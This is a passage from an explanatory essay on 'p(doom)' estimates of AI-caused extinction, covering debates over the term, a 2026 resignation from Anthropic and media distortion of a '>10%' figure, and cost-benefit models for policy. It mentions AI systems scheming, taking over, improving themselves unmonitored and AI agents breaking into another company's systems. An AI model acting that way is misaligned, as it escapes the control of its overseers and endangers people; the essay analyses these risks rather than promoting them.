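One reply is that people can sensibly give probabilities for things they can affect. A citizen in wartime may ask whether her country is likely to win, even though that depends on what she and everyone else do. A school football captain whose team is about to play professionals can expect to lose and still try hard to win. A p(doom) already includes a guess about how hard people will try to prevent extinction.

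Defenders add that one person's actions hardly affect the probability. A commenter under the "dumb meme" post estimated that p(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between his best and worst possible behaviour. By that estimate, including his own actions in a forecast makes almost no difference.

Others answered that "we" consists of many people who could each say this. If a thousand people can each lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, and their efforts add up, together they can lower it by 10 points. Some also argued that people who reason alike tend to make the same choice, so each should decide as if for the whole group. Another commenter doubted that different people reason similarly enough for that. The first argument doesn't depend on this similarity, and it explains well enough why people vote and campaign.

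The defence is weakest for the people Nielsen complained about. The head of a leading AI company, or a senior researcher whom colleagues would follow, could plausibly change the risk by far more than 0.01 points. When such a person says "my p(doom) is 20 per cent", they are partly predicting their own decisions.

One way round this, which follows from Yudkowsky's first objection in his thread, is to ask for the probability of doom given a particular course of action. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that governments will agree to halt the development of superintelligence. She puts doom at 10 per cent if they do and 60 per cent if they don't, so her p(doom) is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 40 per cent. Her neighbour also says 40 per cent but thinks a halt would make no difference, so only she has good reason to campaign for one.

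*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends at least separating the overall risk from the risk if people build superintelligence soon, under present conditions and with present techniques. A commenter objected that researchers will be using different techniques by the time anyone builds superintelligence, so the second figure could greatly overstate the danger, and expected people to quote that figure as a forecast of what will happen.

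The evidence on whether stating a number makes people fatalistic consists of a few conflicting personal reports. Nielsen heard fatalism from people at AI companies. A commenter under the "dumb meme" post concluded that if doom is fairly likely, only a few people will have any control over it, so almost nobody else should care. But a forecaster who replied to the same post said that when his p(doom) rose from 70 to 80 per cent, he thought harder about whether he was doing the most useful things he could, and that when it fell to 60, he became more confident that his work could succeed. One defender of the term thinks complacency is a more common problem than fatalism, because people at AI companies who assume that things will probably be fine keep building the technology and avoid causing trouble.

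### Yudkowsky's other objections

In the same thread, Yudkowsky wrote that people with the same number may have "wildly different models" of what will happen, as the woman and her neighbour do. He also said that most people have never had even basic training in calibration, so they can't give a meaningful p(doom) when someone demands one. The AI Impacts results changed with the wording of the question, which gives him some support.

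His most unusual objection is that putting an intuition into numbers may distort it. He describes p(doom) figures as rough log-odds, a scale on which going from a 1 in 1,000 chance of survival to 1 in 500 is as big a step as going from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2, because each roughly doubles the odds. He avoids making himself think in these terms because he fears it would do "violence" to what he actually believes.

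A LessWrong user told Eliezer Yudkowsky that p(doom) was a predictable result of "Death with Dignity", his April Fools' Day essay, which discussed humanity's chances of survival in log-odds. Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about fighting to improve the odds and that he had never tried to estimate them in it.

One commenter wanted a fuller defence of the claim that numbers make it harder to think, because numbers are clear and someone who states several can check whether they are consistent. Another compared a p(doom) to the concluding sentence of an essay, which sums up what came before but can't replace it. These views are compatible, since a person can work out what they believe without numbers and then use numbers to check for contradictions.

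Yudkowsky would rather ask, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" An answer such as "a worldwide ban on large training runs" or "nothing" reveals much more about how someone thinks AI works than a figure such as 30 per cent. Commenters soon found problems with the question, asking whose policy he meant and what to say if several measures would help but none would be enough alone. One also asked whether "prevent" means a risk of 10 per cent, 1 per cent or zero, which brings back the need for a probability.

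A commenter who thinks constantly about how to prevent AI takeover considered it "crazy" never to give an overall estimate of its probability, but he mostly uses conditional probabilities himself. These include how likely takeover is if AI systems scheme (pretend to cooperate while secretly pursuing other goals) and how likely it is if a responsible company has a three-year lead. They are close to the action-conditional probabilities that Yudkowsky wants, so the two men disagree mainly about whether the overall figure is worth stating.

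### Getting people to say what they think

The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda refuses to state his p(doom). When an interviewer asked for it, he replied that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies they matter more than they do. His refusal avoids false precision, but listeners can't tell whether he thinks disaster is remote or likely.

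Supporters of asking people for their p(doom) think the answers are worth having and hard to get otherwise. One commenter under the "dumb meme" post has met many AI safety researchers who seem cheerful and never mention danger, though some of them privately expect disaster. They don't bring it up because they have said it a dozen times already, don't want to sound like propagandists, or find their technical work more interesting. According to the commenter, they usually share this expectation when asked for a p(doom), even if they first complain about the term.

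The commenter is uneasy about p(doom) too. He wrote that people would be appalled by a catchphrase for the probability that some ethnic group will be murdered in the next three years, and that p(doom) refers to the death of everyone.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends using a person's answer to decide what to discuss next. This works better with high answers than with low ones. An AI developer who says 80 per cent has accepted that the danger is serious, so the conversation can move straight to practical matters such as the internal politics of AI companies. An answer of 0.5 per cent is less helpful because it doesn't show whether the developer has studied the arguments and rejected them.

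Asking for someone's P(doom) is most useful when two people don't yet know each other's views. Between people who already know the arguments, even this defender would rather discuss how the world might survive. Yet these people are the most likely to have a number ready and to think less of someone whose number they think is wrong.

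## How the numbers reach the public

Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put her p(doom) at about 15 per cent and called herself an optimist. Among people who exchange these estimates, that is a fair description, because her figure is lower than Yoshua Bengio's 20 per cent and far lower than the 80 or 90 per cent that some safety researchers give. Someone who had never heard of p(doom) might think she had misspoken, because 15 per cent is only slightly lower than the chance of dying in a round of Russian roulette. That listener has understood the number too, but is comparing it with the risks people accept in daily life instead of with other people's p(doom).

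In September 2026 an audience of the second kind, many millions strong, came across one of these estimates within a few days.

### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds AI* reported that he thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but they felt they must reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He gave no probability of extinction, but wrote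 that the developers of this technology sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put his estimate at ">10% within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In a follow-up, he said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

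Two other Anthropic researchers backed Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Benton and Marks had kept their jobs, so their statements are harder to attribute to the kind of grievance that people who quit in protest may have.

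Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, though, and one person can account for several. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, put the count at over 150 million two days after the resignation, and the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put it at 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million views. Hubinger's reply drew more than 10 million, a small fraction of Coxon's total, so many people probably first saw the 10 per cent figure in a news report.

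Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many*, reports that the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Lichtenberg also counts Senator Bernie Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI development as a response. But Sanders had already written to the heads of AI companies in August asking for a pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, so his work on the bill is weaker evidence that the posts changed anyone's mind.

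Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. In August it had assessed the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm as low, but said it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did respond, and paddo quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but complains that he then published a plan to keep building.

On 13 November, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, Coxon added that a slide from the company's presentation to investors had been an important factor in his leaving, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). The slide shows a steeply rising line for Anthropic's training efficiency. The line runs to October 2026, a month after he left, so he had presumably seen an earlier version or the data behind it. He read the rise as a sign that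 progress was speeding up and that AI was close to automating the improvements, and he asked for a pause on the most advanced models in the following year.

The vertical axis has no numbers, and according to a footnote, the points' positions are only illustrative. Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the footnote left the graph without any content, while a former Anthropic employee called it standard legal wording. Coxon himself accepted that the graph does not strictly imply a runaway improvement in software. Anthropic did not comment on the graph.

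### How the figure changed in transmission

Hubinger's estimate has a named speaker, a minimum probability and a deadline of September 2036, while Coxon's posts have an earlier deadline and no probability. News reports soon mixed the two or left parts out. Besides the Los Angeles Times and paddo, examples include the Toronto French-language newspaper L'Express, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), and Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*.

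| Text | Whose belief | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's post | Hubinger | Over 10% | Within the next decade |
| Coxon's posts | "The people building AI" | None | End of the decade |
| Los Angeles Times, summary | "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" | Over 10% | This decade |
| paddo | Anthropic's alignment lead | Over 10% | This decade |
| L'Express | Coxon | 10% | Within ten years |
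| CBS News, headline | An Anthropic researcher | Over 10% | None |
| TRT Haber, on Coxon | People who develop AI | None | Within ten years |

Replacing "the next decade" with "this decade" makes the largest difference. The 2020s end a little over three years after Hubinger wrote. If the risk were the same in every year, a 10 per cent chance by September 2036 would mean about 3 per cent by the end of 2029. Under the same assumption, someone who gave 10 per cent by the end of 2029 would give 27 per cent by September 2036. The Los Angeles Times printed both versions on one page, with "this decade" in the summary and "within the next decade" in the article.

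The mistake is easy to make, because Hubinger was replying to Coxon's warning about "the end of the decade". TRT Haber made the opposite mistake and gave Coxon's warning Hubinger's longer deadline. Turkish speakers usually say "ten years" for a decade, so Coxon's phrase translates as something like "by the end of ten years". Further down, the article changed this to "within ten years".

L'Express credited the estimate to Coxon, so readers could not tell that it came from the person in charge of the company's alignment research. It also turned a minimum, "over 10 per cent", into an exact figure, although the original wording could describe a belief of 11 per cent or 60 per cent.

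The CBS News headline combines two of Hubinger's sentences and presents 10 per cent as the chance that AI "could" kill all humans. Taken literally, that is the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone. Someone might put that chance at 90 per cent and still think there is only a 10 per cent chance that AI will do it. Most readers probably understood the figure as Hubinger meant it.

International Business Times quotes Marks as saying that developers believe AI could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Nolan quotes him without the words in brackets, which turns a statement about several kinds of disaster into one about extinction alone.

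Nolan then called Hubinger's figure close to the result of AI Impacts' 2022 survey, where the typical researcher put the chance of a disaster caused by losing control of AI at 10 per cent. But the survey question had no deadline and counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. Hubinger put the chance of extinction alone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, so he is considerably more worried than the typical respondent.

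### Shorthand or safety alarm

Axios best explained why the number caused such a shock. It wrote that people inside a laboratory may say 10 per cent as shorthand for "enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology", but hardly anyone outside would accept such odds of disaster from an airliner, a medicine or a nuclear plant. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company still did not know how to make it safe. People outside the laboratories increasingly hear the warnings this way.

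An engineer who says 10 per cent may mean that she can't rule out disaster, can't calculate its probability, and would be uncomfortable saying either 1 per cent or 50. A listener who thinks the figure came from a test has misunderstood her, but would still be alarmed to learn that it was a guess. Few passengers would feel better about boarding a new aircraft if Boeing's head of safety explained that the one-in-ten chance of a crash was only a guess, because nobody had ever flown anything like it.

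The comparison with flying is also misleading because a passenger who refuses to fly stays safe, whereas many people at AI companies think that if they stop, someone more reckless will carry on. Their position is something like that of a patient who accepts an operation with a 10 per cent risk of death because the disease is more dangerous. Anthropic's staff may see a 10 per cent risk as an improvement if they believe it would be 20 per cent with a rival in the lead. Coxon described their reasoning in much this way and called the result a "hubristic gamble". Unlike the patient, the public has not been asked to consent.

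### Why this warning spread

View counts show how many times a post appeared on a screen but don't measure how many people believed it. Lichtenberg points out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and he attributes most of the difference to timing. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI for his warning to build on. In February and March 2026, polls by Gallup and others found that opinion on data centres had moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's resignation, 64 per cent of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about rising electricity prices.

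Forlini and Harford both mention the attack on Hugging Face, which had given people a concrete example of AI agents breaking into another company's systems. Forlini also thinks Hubinger's quick agreement made the warning seem more serious. All of these conditions were present in September 2026 but absent in May 2023, so we can't tell from a handful of resignations which mattered most.

The polls are about data centres and electricity bills, and someone who opposes a nearby data centre because of its effect on his bills may have no opinion about extinction. To test how hearing a p(doom) affects people, a researcher could show randomly chosen groups the same warning with "over 10 per cent", with "a real possibility", or with no estimate, then ask how likely they think extinction is, how much they trust the speaker, and how much they worry about deepfakes or jobs. Severin Field's experiment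 with short texts had a similar design, but his participants were machine-learning specialists, so his results are weak evidence of how the public reacts to a headline.

Lichtenberg also offers what he calls a less comfortable explanation. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. In a related process, an information cascade, people stop relying on their own judgement because so many others have already made up their minds.

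Suppose people decide one after another whether to share a warning, and each has a private impression of it that is right 70 per cent of the time. If the first two share it, the third can infer that both found it convincing. Even if her own impression is unfavourable, their two favourable ones outweigh it, so she shares the warning, and so does everyone after her. If the warning is false, there is a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two are both wrong, and the later shares then add no evidence, however many there are.

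A true warning can spread through a cascade as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to believe him more or less than people believed Hinton.

### The marketing charge

Many people saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a share offering in June, and reports suggested it might be worth nearly $2 trillion. A warning that a company's product might kill everyone implies that the product is extremely powerful. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked, but that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Others suspect the leading companies of inviting regulation that would keep new competitors out.

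Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says critics see hypocrisy or marketing when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development. It responds that the companies work with new models weeks before anyone else, so they are often warning about progress the public can't see. This may well be true, but outsiders who doubt the companies' motives would have to trust them to accept it.

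Coxon wrote in his posts that this was "not a marketing stunt", and Forlini thought Coxon had shielded himself from the charge by giving up his Anthropic shares. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that employees had to stay for six months before they owned any shares, and that Coxon left after four, so he did not yet own any. But if he had stayed two more months, he would have received his first shares in early November, just before an offering that valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

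He also kept his shares in OpenAI. At Stanford University on 9 November he agreed that they were "blood money" and explained that he liked money. A few days later, after some ridicule, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

Coxon's finances matter little to the 10 per cent figure, because it came from Hubinger, who still worked for the company. A better defence of Hubinger is that he said publicly that his employer had no plan for controlling the technology it was trying to build, which someone trying to attract investors would be unlikely to say. People with no shares to sell have also given similar numbers. About half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, who answered privately, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

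The critics have a better case on self-improving AI. In a video for investors, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said the company keeps finding ways to train the same model with less computing power. According to Infobae, he said Anthropic believes these savings could come even faster as recursive self-improvement approaches and Claude, its AI model, finds them for itself. Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment research, had named recursive self-improvement as the source of his fear that AI might lead to extinction. The company was presenting the same development to investors as a reason to buy shares. Both men may have been sincere, but outsiders' suspicion is understandable.

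### Invented precision and missing expertise

Josh Marshall, the founder of the political news site Talking Points Memo, thought the numbers were absurd. He imagined AI company staff introducing themselves as "an under 10% guy" or "a 50+ guy", with somebody choosing 27 per cent just to stand out. In his view, they put probabilities on things they have no framework for judging. He connected the habit with venture capital, where investors back ten young teams with almost absurd promises because one might succeed. He suggested that people who work in that world get used to talking in grand terms with no limits.

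Marshall's joke about 27 per cent fits the blogger who arrived at 17.42 per cent, but not Hubinger, who said only "over 10 per cent". Marshall's complaint about the missing framework is more serious, and is essentially the one Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made at length. Scott Alexander's reply to that complaint applies here. Without a number, Hubinger would have said what Coxon did, that AI "could" kill everyone, which would be true even if the chance were one in a million. By giving a figure, he told the public that he meant a much higher chance.

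Marshall also reported the AI critic Gary Marcus's point that most insiders who expect doom know very little about the fields from which the extinction would come. Someone who knows how to train a language model doesn't necessarily know how hard it is to make a pathogen that kills everyone, or to disable every power grid. Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, though he called Coxon's account of how the companies think "disconcerting (and plausible)". Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that such forecasts can't be tested is related, because a virologist can't check a forecast that doesn't mention a virus.

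The objection affects some parts of a p(doom) more than others. Suppose an alignment researcher gives a 50 per cent chance to people losing control of AI, and a 20 per cent chance to extinction if they do, so his p(doom) is 10 per cent. He is well placed to judge the first number because controlling AI is his job, but he has no special knowledge behind the second. If specialists in disease and infrastructure persuaded him to lower the second to 2 per cent, his p(doom) would fall to 1 per cent, while his estimate of losing control would stay at 50 per cent. Hubinger was most specific about the part he knows best when he said that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence.

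### Whether extinction crowds out other dangers

Marshall accepts that extinction may be a real risk but calls it a "wildly unhelpful prism" for understanding AI, because every other harm looks trivial beside it. He would rather people thought about a rogue AI that takes over the electrical grid in the Pacific Northwest and locks everyone out. People would probably get the grid back, but the damage could be enormous, and engineers can work out how likely such a takeover is.

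Harford worries more broadly that AI companies have captured attention that used to go to nuclear war, terrorism, climate change and pandemics, and he writes that the most dangerous risks are those people stop noticing. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI forecasters, whose figures change weekly, give him some support. When he looked, they put the chance of a catastrophe killing about a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 8.5 per cent from all causes and under 5 per cent from AI. On those numbers, someone who thought only about AI would ignore at least two fifths of the danger.

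If talk of extinction has distracted the public, people must be less concerned about other harms than they would otherwise have been. The data-centre polls can't show this because they predate Coxon's resignation. They do show that worry about ordinary harms was already widespread, and Axios says that before he resigned the backlash against AI had centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Among AI researchers, at least, the two kinds of worry coexist, since most of those AI Impacts surveyed in 2024 were also seriously concerned about false information.

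The charge is more plausible for newspapers and legislatures, which have limited space and time. Sanders planned to brief senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers" in the week after the posts, and any time senators spend on extinction leaves less for deepfakes. But some of the work overlaps. Marshall's rogue system on the power grid and Hubinger's superintelligence both involve AI doing things its makers never intended, so better methods of control could help with both.

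### Starting the conversation or avoiding it

Harford ended his column by asking whether "the ritual exchange of P(doom) estimates" is a good way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. He compared it to a mainframe manufacturer's careful forecast of world demand for computing power. The forecast might have been accurate, but the company had not considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, which mattered far more to its future.

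Forlini writes that after the September episode, a friend who covers arts and culture asked her group chat about the "impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it", the first time such a warning had come up there. Forlini could not find an answer in Coxon's posts. He named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should resign, and he addressed his main appeal to other AI researchers. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and predicted that the fear would lead to terrible policy. Forlini was more forgiving, and thought a warning with few details might make it easier for other employees to speak without having to prove everything.

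Coxon became more specific over the next two months. By November he was saying that only political action would slow the companies down and that Anthropic should refuse to attempt recursive self-improvement, but by then many reports were about his shares. At Stanford he also said he was unsure whether he should have resigned, because he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research.

Hubinger's follow-up post would have been a better place to start than his estimate of "over 10 per cent". In it, he explains that he thinks today's models pose little risk and that he fears systems which improve themselves. Readers who know this can ask whether companies should be allowed to build such systems, as well as whether to believe his estimate. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon stood outside the company's San Francisco headquarters with protesters who wanted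 a ban on building them.

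## Whether the numbers can guide policy, and what could replace them

The protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters wanted a ban on self-improving AI. To decide whether to agree, a government would need to estimate how much danger a ban would remove and what would be lost because of it, and a p(doom) provides neither estimate.

### The change in risk

Economists usually approach such choices through expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose 8.3 billion people are alive and extinction would kill them all. A measure that cuts the risk by a tenth, from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, saves 1 per cent of 8.3 billion lives in expectation, or 83 million. The measure would save either everyone or nobody, but expected-value reasoning treats a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone as equal to saving 83 million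 people for certain. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, cutting it by a tenth saves 830,000 lives in expectation.

The value of a measure depends as much on the share of the risk it removes as on the size of the risk. Someone with a p(doom) of 1 per cent who thinks a measure would halve the danger should value it at an expected 41.5 million lives, while someone with a p(doom) of 90 per cent who thinks it would achieve nothing has no reason to fund it.

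A p(doom) may also be low because the speaker expects the policy under debate to be adopted. A senator who puts p(doom) at 1 per cent because she expects strict regulation can't use that figure as a reason to vote against the regulation.

To weigh lives against costs, a government has to decide what it would pay to save one. Suppose it would pay $1 million, and its officials are considering four measures, with invented costs and effects:

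| Measure | Cost | Effect on extinction risk | Other benefits | Worthwhile if p(doom) is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect hospitals and power grids from cyberattacks | $20 billion | Removes 1% of it | $30 billion | Any figure |
| Research on controlling superintelligence | $1 billion | Removes 1% of it | None | Above 0.0012% |
| Halt the largest training runs | $10 trillion | Removes 10% of it | None | Above 1.2% |
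| A ban that drives developers to a less careful country | $1 trillion | Adds 10% to it | None | Never |

If extinction were certain, removing a tenth of the risk would save 830 million expected lives, worth $830 trillion. The halt costs 1.2 per cent of that, so it is worthwhile only if p(doom) is above 1.2 per cent. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. With these invented costs, a typical superforecaster would reject the halt and a typical AI expert would support it, but both should fund the research and protect the hospitals.

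A restriction can lead to deaths if it delays medical advances. TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes "effective accelerationists", who want faster AI development partly because they expect it to bring such advances. About 60 million people die each year. If new treatments would have prevented 1 per cent of those deaths, a halt that delayed them by ten years would lead to 6 million deaths. That is more than the 830,000 lives the halt would save in expectation at a p(doom) of 0.1 per cent, but far fewer than the 83 million it would save at 10 per cent.

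People also disagree about whether some restrictions would reduce the danger. *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam, 2026) argues for spreading AI widely, including through open models, which anyone can download and modify. Naam considers concentrated power the greatest risk and thinks broad access helps people defend their own systems. But he would change his mind if he believed that an AI model by itself "could pose a material extinction risk". His view of open models therefore depends on the probability of extinction, though he doesn't say how large a risk would be material.

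### Reasons the public can examine

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a political argument as well as a statistical one. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who impose a burdensome restriction because of a probability owe the public an explanation of it, which the forecaster has to provide. A ban on open models, for example, would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from them. Officials would have to explain to them why they should make that sacrifice, but estimates of extinction risk are based on neither past cases nor a tested theory.

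The objection applies only to public policy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of extinction may help companies and other private decision makers.

Their principle can also support a restriction. A company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to whatever danger there is, because its managers believe the danger is small enough or the benefits large enough. Reasonable people can reject that belief too. Governments make drug companies prove that a medicine is safe before selling it, but they don't require the same of book publishers. Who has to produce the evidence about AI depends on whether it is more like a medicine or a book, and estimating p(doom) can't settle that.

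A government that waits for better evidence is also making a choice under uncertainty. If the risk turns out to be high, waiting could be the most harmful policy. Narayanan and Kapoor advise choosing policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One reader accepted this advice but pointed out that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and wanted those policies to work if the risk were high as well.

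Taken literally, that advice gives extinction no weight, because a measure whose other benefits justify it when the risk is negligible is worth adopting whatever p(doom) is. The research in the table has no other benefits, so it would fail that test, even though it is worthwhile at any p(doom) above about 1 in 83,000. Someone who doubts every published estimate could still think the true probability is higher than that.

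Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies to suit "a range of possible estimates" of the risk. The Metaculus product manager who answered their essay asked what range they meant. The halt in the table fails at every estimate from 0.001 to 1 per cent and passes at every estimate from 2 to 50 per cent. Both ranges fit the phrase, so two officials could agree to the principle without realising that they disagree about the halt.

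She also gave an example from the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021 *Foreign Policy* described an attack as unlikely, in January President Biden called it a "distinct possibility", and in February an Al Jazeera headline said it would not happen. A reader would have struggled to combine these statements. Over the same period the forecast on Metaculus rose from 34 to 45 and then 70 per cent, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that rough numbers can help people follow a changing danger. But those forecasters could draw on troop movements and earlier wars, and they learned within weeks whether they were right.

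### Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that the stakes are so large that they outweigh any doubt about the probability. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God probably doesn't exist, because the possible reward is infinite. Some arguments about extinction have the same form. A measure that lowers the risk by one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of a life in expectation among the people now living. If extinction would also prevent the births of 10 million billion future people, the same measure saves 10,000 lives in expectation. With enough future people, any measure against extinction takes priority over everything else.

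This reasoning gives little practical guidance, because nobody can tell whether a policy lowers the risk by one in a trillion or raises it by the same amount. An error in either direction would matter equally.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that even a 1 per cent risk to people alive today would justify drastic policies, such as stopping AI development. Their arithmetic is right, since 1 per cent of 8.3 billion people is 83 million expected deaths. But this is no longer Pascal's wager, because a 1 per cent chance of death is serious without infinite stakes. People buy insurance and wear seat belts against risks well below 1 per cent. The dispute is then about whether the 1 per cent estimate is well founded.

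Their October 2026 follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, confirms that they have no general objection to expected value, though they reject extending it to longtermism and AI extinction. They see nothing wrong with using it for biological risks, and they credit effective altruists with using it to reveal how badly governments prepare for pandemics.

A well-founded number evidently isn't enough to change policy. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 report that warned of a respiratory disease killing 50 to 80 million people and put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year. For 8.3 billion people, that is about $8 billion to $17 billion a year. If such a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, it would kill an average of 500,000 to 800,000 people a year. Preparation that prevented a tenth of those deaths would cost roughly $100,000 to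 $330,000 per life saved. Yet governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 international panels have made since the 2009 flu pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor think the main reason is that voters reward politicians more for relief after a disaster than for preparation beforehand.

A less well-founded number can attract far more attention. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the modest coverage of the summer's attacks by AI agents with the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation. They favour a "big tent" for AI safety, and object that the culture around p(doom) prioritises extinction and superintelligence over dangers such as cyberattacks and the slow decay of institutions.

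People with very different expectations can agree on some policies. Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, compare two camps. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, likens AI to electricity and the internet. Measures that suit both views include keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, making developers more open about their work, independent audits, and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. Narayanan and Kapoor advise against restricting AI development, but the last measure restricts what companies may build, so the two camps are closer than that advice suggests.

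### A planner who weighs growth against extinction

Economists have used p(doom) to ask how much risk the benefits of AI could justify. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford University, asks in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) when society should continue rapid progress in AI and when it should stop. In a 2023 lecture for the online series Markus' Academy, he presented two models in which a "social planner", an imaginary ruler who wants the best for everyone, chooses whether to use AI.

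The planner's answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Another $1,000 means more to a poor person than to a millionaire, and economists describe how much more with a number called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, written θ. The higher θ is, the less a rich society gains from becoming richer.

A simplified version, with invented figures, shows how much θ matters. Suppose people consume 50 times what they need to survive, and AI could raise their consumption by 10 per cent a year for 40 years, or about 45-fold. If θ is 1, well-being is the natural logarithm of consumption, so AI would raise it from 3.9 to 7.7. The planner would accept an extinction risk of about 50 per cent, because an even chance of 7.7 is about as good as a certain 3.9. If θ is 2, well-being cannot exceed 1 and is already 0.98, so the planner would accept a risk of only 2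 per cent, even in return for unlimited wealth. Jones writes that when θ is above 1, "consumption gains have sharply diminishing returns and life becomes increasingly valuable".

Jones also considers AI that cures diseases. Extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Someone with 40 years left to live, who cared only about living longer, would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of dying now if AI would otherwise extend that to 80 years, even with no extra wealth. The planner would accept the same risk only by ignoring the future generations that extinction would prevent.

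Results from such models also depend on the programming. A post that extends Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, calculated how long society should pause AI development. In August 2025 its author reported that the code had found answers better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. With the corrected code, the best choice in some cases is to pause.

### Four probabilities and one value judgement

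Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, add the possibility that disaster comes long after AI takes over. They consider transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and divide p(doom) into four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over if it arrives (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare if it takes over (p₃), and that, if its goals are good at first, it can't correct them when circumstances change (p₄). Then

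p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50 per cent, p(doom) is about 19 per cent. If they are 100, 30, 30 and 50 per cent, it is about 20 per cent. In the first case, there is a 50 per cent chance that transformative AI never arrives. In the second, it certainly arrives, and there is a 70 per cent chance that it makes people richer without taking over. A ban would therefore sacrifice very different benefits in the two cases, even though p(doom) is almost the same.

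Growiec and Prettner then ask what risk of extinction a planner would accept. They assume that consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year without an AI takeover. In their main case, it grows by 30 per cent a year after a takeover by a well-behaved AI, and the planner discounts future well-being by 3 per cent a year. They assume that a misaligned AI kills everyone immediately. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept, and its last column repeats the calculation with a different assumption about how rich people are now.

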